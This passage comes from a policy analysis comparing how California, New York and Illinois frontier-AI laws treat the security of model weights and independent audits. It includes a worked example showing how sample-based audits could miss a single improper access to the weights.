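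Better auditing may have prevented some breaches and shifted others to portable devices. Suppose 1,000 companies have 12 breaches a year, and better auditing cuts this to five. The new controls may have stopped seven network breaches and shifted none. Or they may have blocked nine, two of which then happened through portable drives. Liu doesn't report device breaches separately, so the results fit both explanations.

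Another of Liu's findings gives a reason to doubt that effective opinions measure strictness. After auditors learned from a breach, their clients reported more control weaknesses but had fewer breaches. A demanding auditor can therefore issue fewer effective opinions at safer companies, and Westland's regressions would treat those companies as the lax ones. Effective opinions are still informative, since companies with no reported weakness had fewer breaches in Liu's data as well, but their meaning depends on how hard the auditor looked.

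Audits could also do harm if companies relied on their auditors in place of more effective protection, a possibility Liu (2020) raised in *Do Auditors Help Prevent Data Breaches?*, an earlier version of the study.

### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. The laws' main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In California and Illinois, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

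The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same wording for a duty that begins in 2028.

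Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, neither law lists the practices a developer must adopt. A developer can comply by following a modest framework, while one with better security breaks the law if it falls slightly short of a more ambitious framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little. In Illinois, the penalty for not following the framework is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

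New York replaced the text of its law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, before it took effect. The new version is closer to California's and also requires developers to publish frameworks, according to Davis Polk. Its duty on weights is therefore probably also to describe the developer's own practices. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. The final version dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

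A version of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits from 2030, giving the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that only Illinois ended up requiring audits.

| Law | Security of weights | Who checks | Time to report an incident |
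|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer describes and follows its own practices | State emergency office receives reports; no required audit | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably similar to California | Financial services department and attorney general; no required audit | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same wording as California, from 2028 | Independent auditor every year from 2028; attorney general can seek penalties | 72 hours |

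The reporting deadlines would rarely apply to a theft of weights. In California and Illinois, a developer must report unauthorized access to weights, or their removal, as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a developer's best model and nobody got hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft on that ground, so these laws will do little to fill the gap in the public record.

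### Devices, contractors and know-how under these laws

The California and Illinois provisions on weights don't mention portable devices, but they cover "transfer" by insiders. The framework therefore has to address an employee copying unreleased weights onto a personal drive without permission. The developer still decides whether to block drives, log their use or rely on some other control.

Neither law defines "unreleased", which could cause disputes. The natural reading is that weights remain unreleased if customers can use the model only through an API, since they get access to the service but not the file. Models that run on phones will usually be too small to reach the compute threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less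 than a five-hundredth of the threshold.

Contractors who could take the weights are in scope, because they are either insiders or outsiders. The Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to ensure that employees and contractors follow the framework. This assessment covers the developer's management and doesn't clearly extend to a contractor's own computers.

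The duty on weights doesn't cover know-how, datasets or API credentials. A developer could include them in its framework, and would have to include some credentials to sensibly explain how it protects the weights. But a framework limited to weights wouldn't have covered Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which apparently included no weights, or the contractors who used an API key to reach Anthropic's models in 2026.

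### How the Illinois audit works

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework section of the Act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

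Auditors are another group of outsiders who could carry secrets away. The Illinois General Assembly therefore lets a developer require auditors to work on site and bar them from taking notes or copying or removing material. These limits make sense for model weights, but an auditor who can't keep notes will have more trouble justifying a critical finding later.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and details whose publication would weaken its security, though it normally has to explain why. Readers may therefore learn that a control on weights failed, but not which one.

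The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but it doesn't create an equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect their work. This is a serious omission if Liu is right, because the improvement in that study came from auditors who had been through an inspection or a client's breach. The first AI auditors will have few earlier clients to learn from, and if developers don't have to disclose most thefts, the auditors may not hear about the failures they could learn most from.

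### A clean report, asset by asset

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep its weights encrypted on approved servers, to require two people to approve each request for access, and to make staff credentials expire within an hour. During the year, employees make 1,200 requests for access. The auditor picks 60 at random, finds that two people approved each request, checks the settings for encryption and credentials, and reports that the developer follows its framework.

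That result is good evidence that the approval system normally works, but poor evidence that nobody misused it. If one of the 1,200 requests lacked a second approval, a sample of 60 would have a 5% chance of including it. If ten did, the chance of finding at least one would still be about 40%. A financial audit can tolerate a few small errors because they may not change the accounts much, but one improper request could be enough to steal the weights. The sample would also miss a theft from a forgotten backup, because the thief would not have filed a request.

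| Asset | What the clean report would tell a reader | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The promised controls worked in the cases the auditor checked | Whether they are strong enough, whether unlisted copies exist, and whether an approved user copied the file |
| Datasets | Almost nothing, unless they are on the same servers as the weights | Who can copy them, and what contractors keep on their own machines |
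| Know-how | Nothing, because this framework doesn't cover it | What is in documents and chats, and what departing staff remember |
| API credentials | Staff credentials for the weights expire as promised | Whether customers' keys have leaked, and how fast the developer revokes them |

The auditor could leave portable devices unexamined in all four rows. The developer in this example never promised to block them, so an employee could plug in a drive every day without giving the auditor a deviation to report. A reader who took the clean report as proof of strict controls in general would make the same mistake as Westland.

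The auditor would learn more by testing prevention and detection directly. With the developer's permission, a tester could try to copy a dummy file the size of the weights onto an unapproved drive, then see whether the copy succeeded and how long the security team took to notice. The Illinois law requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which could include such a test but doesn't have to.
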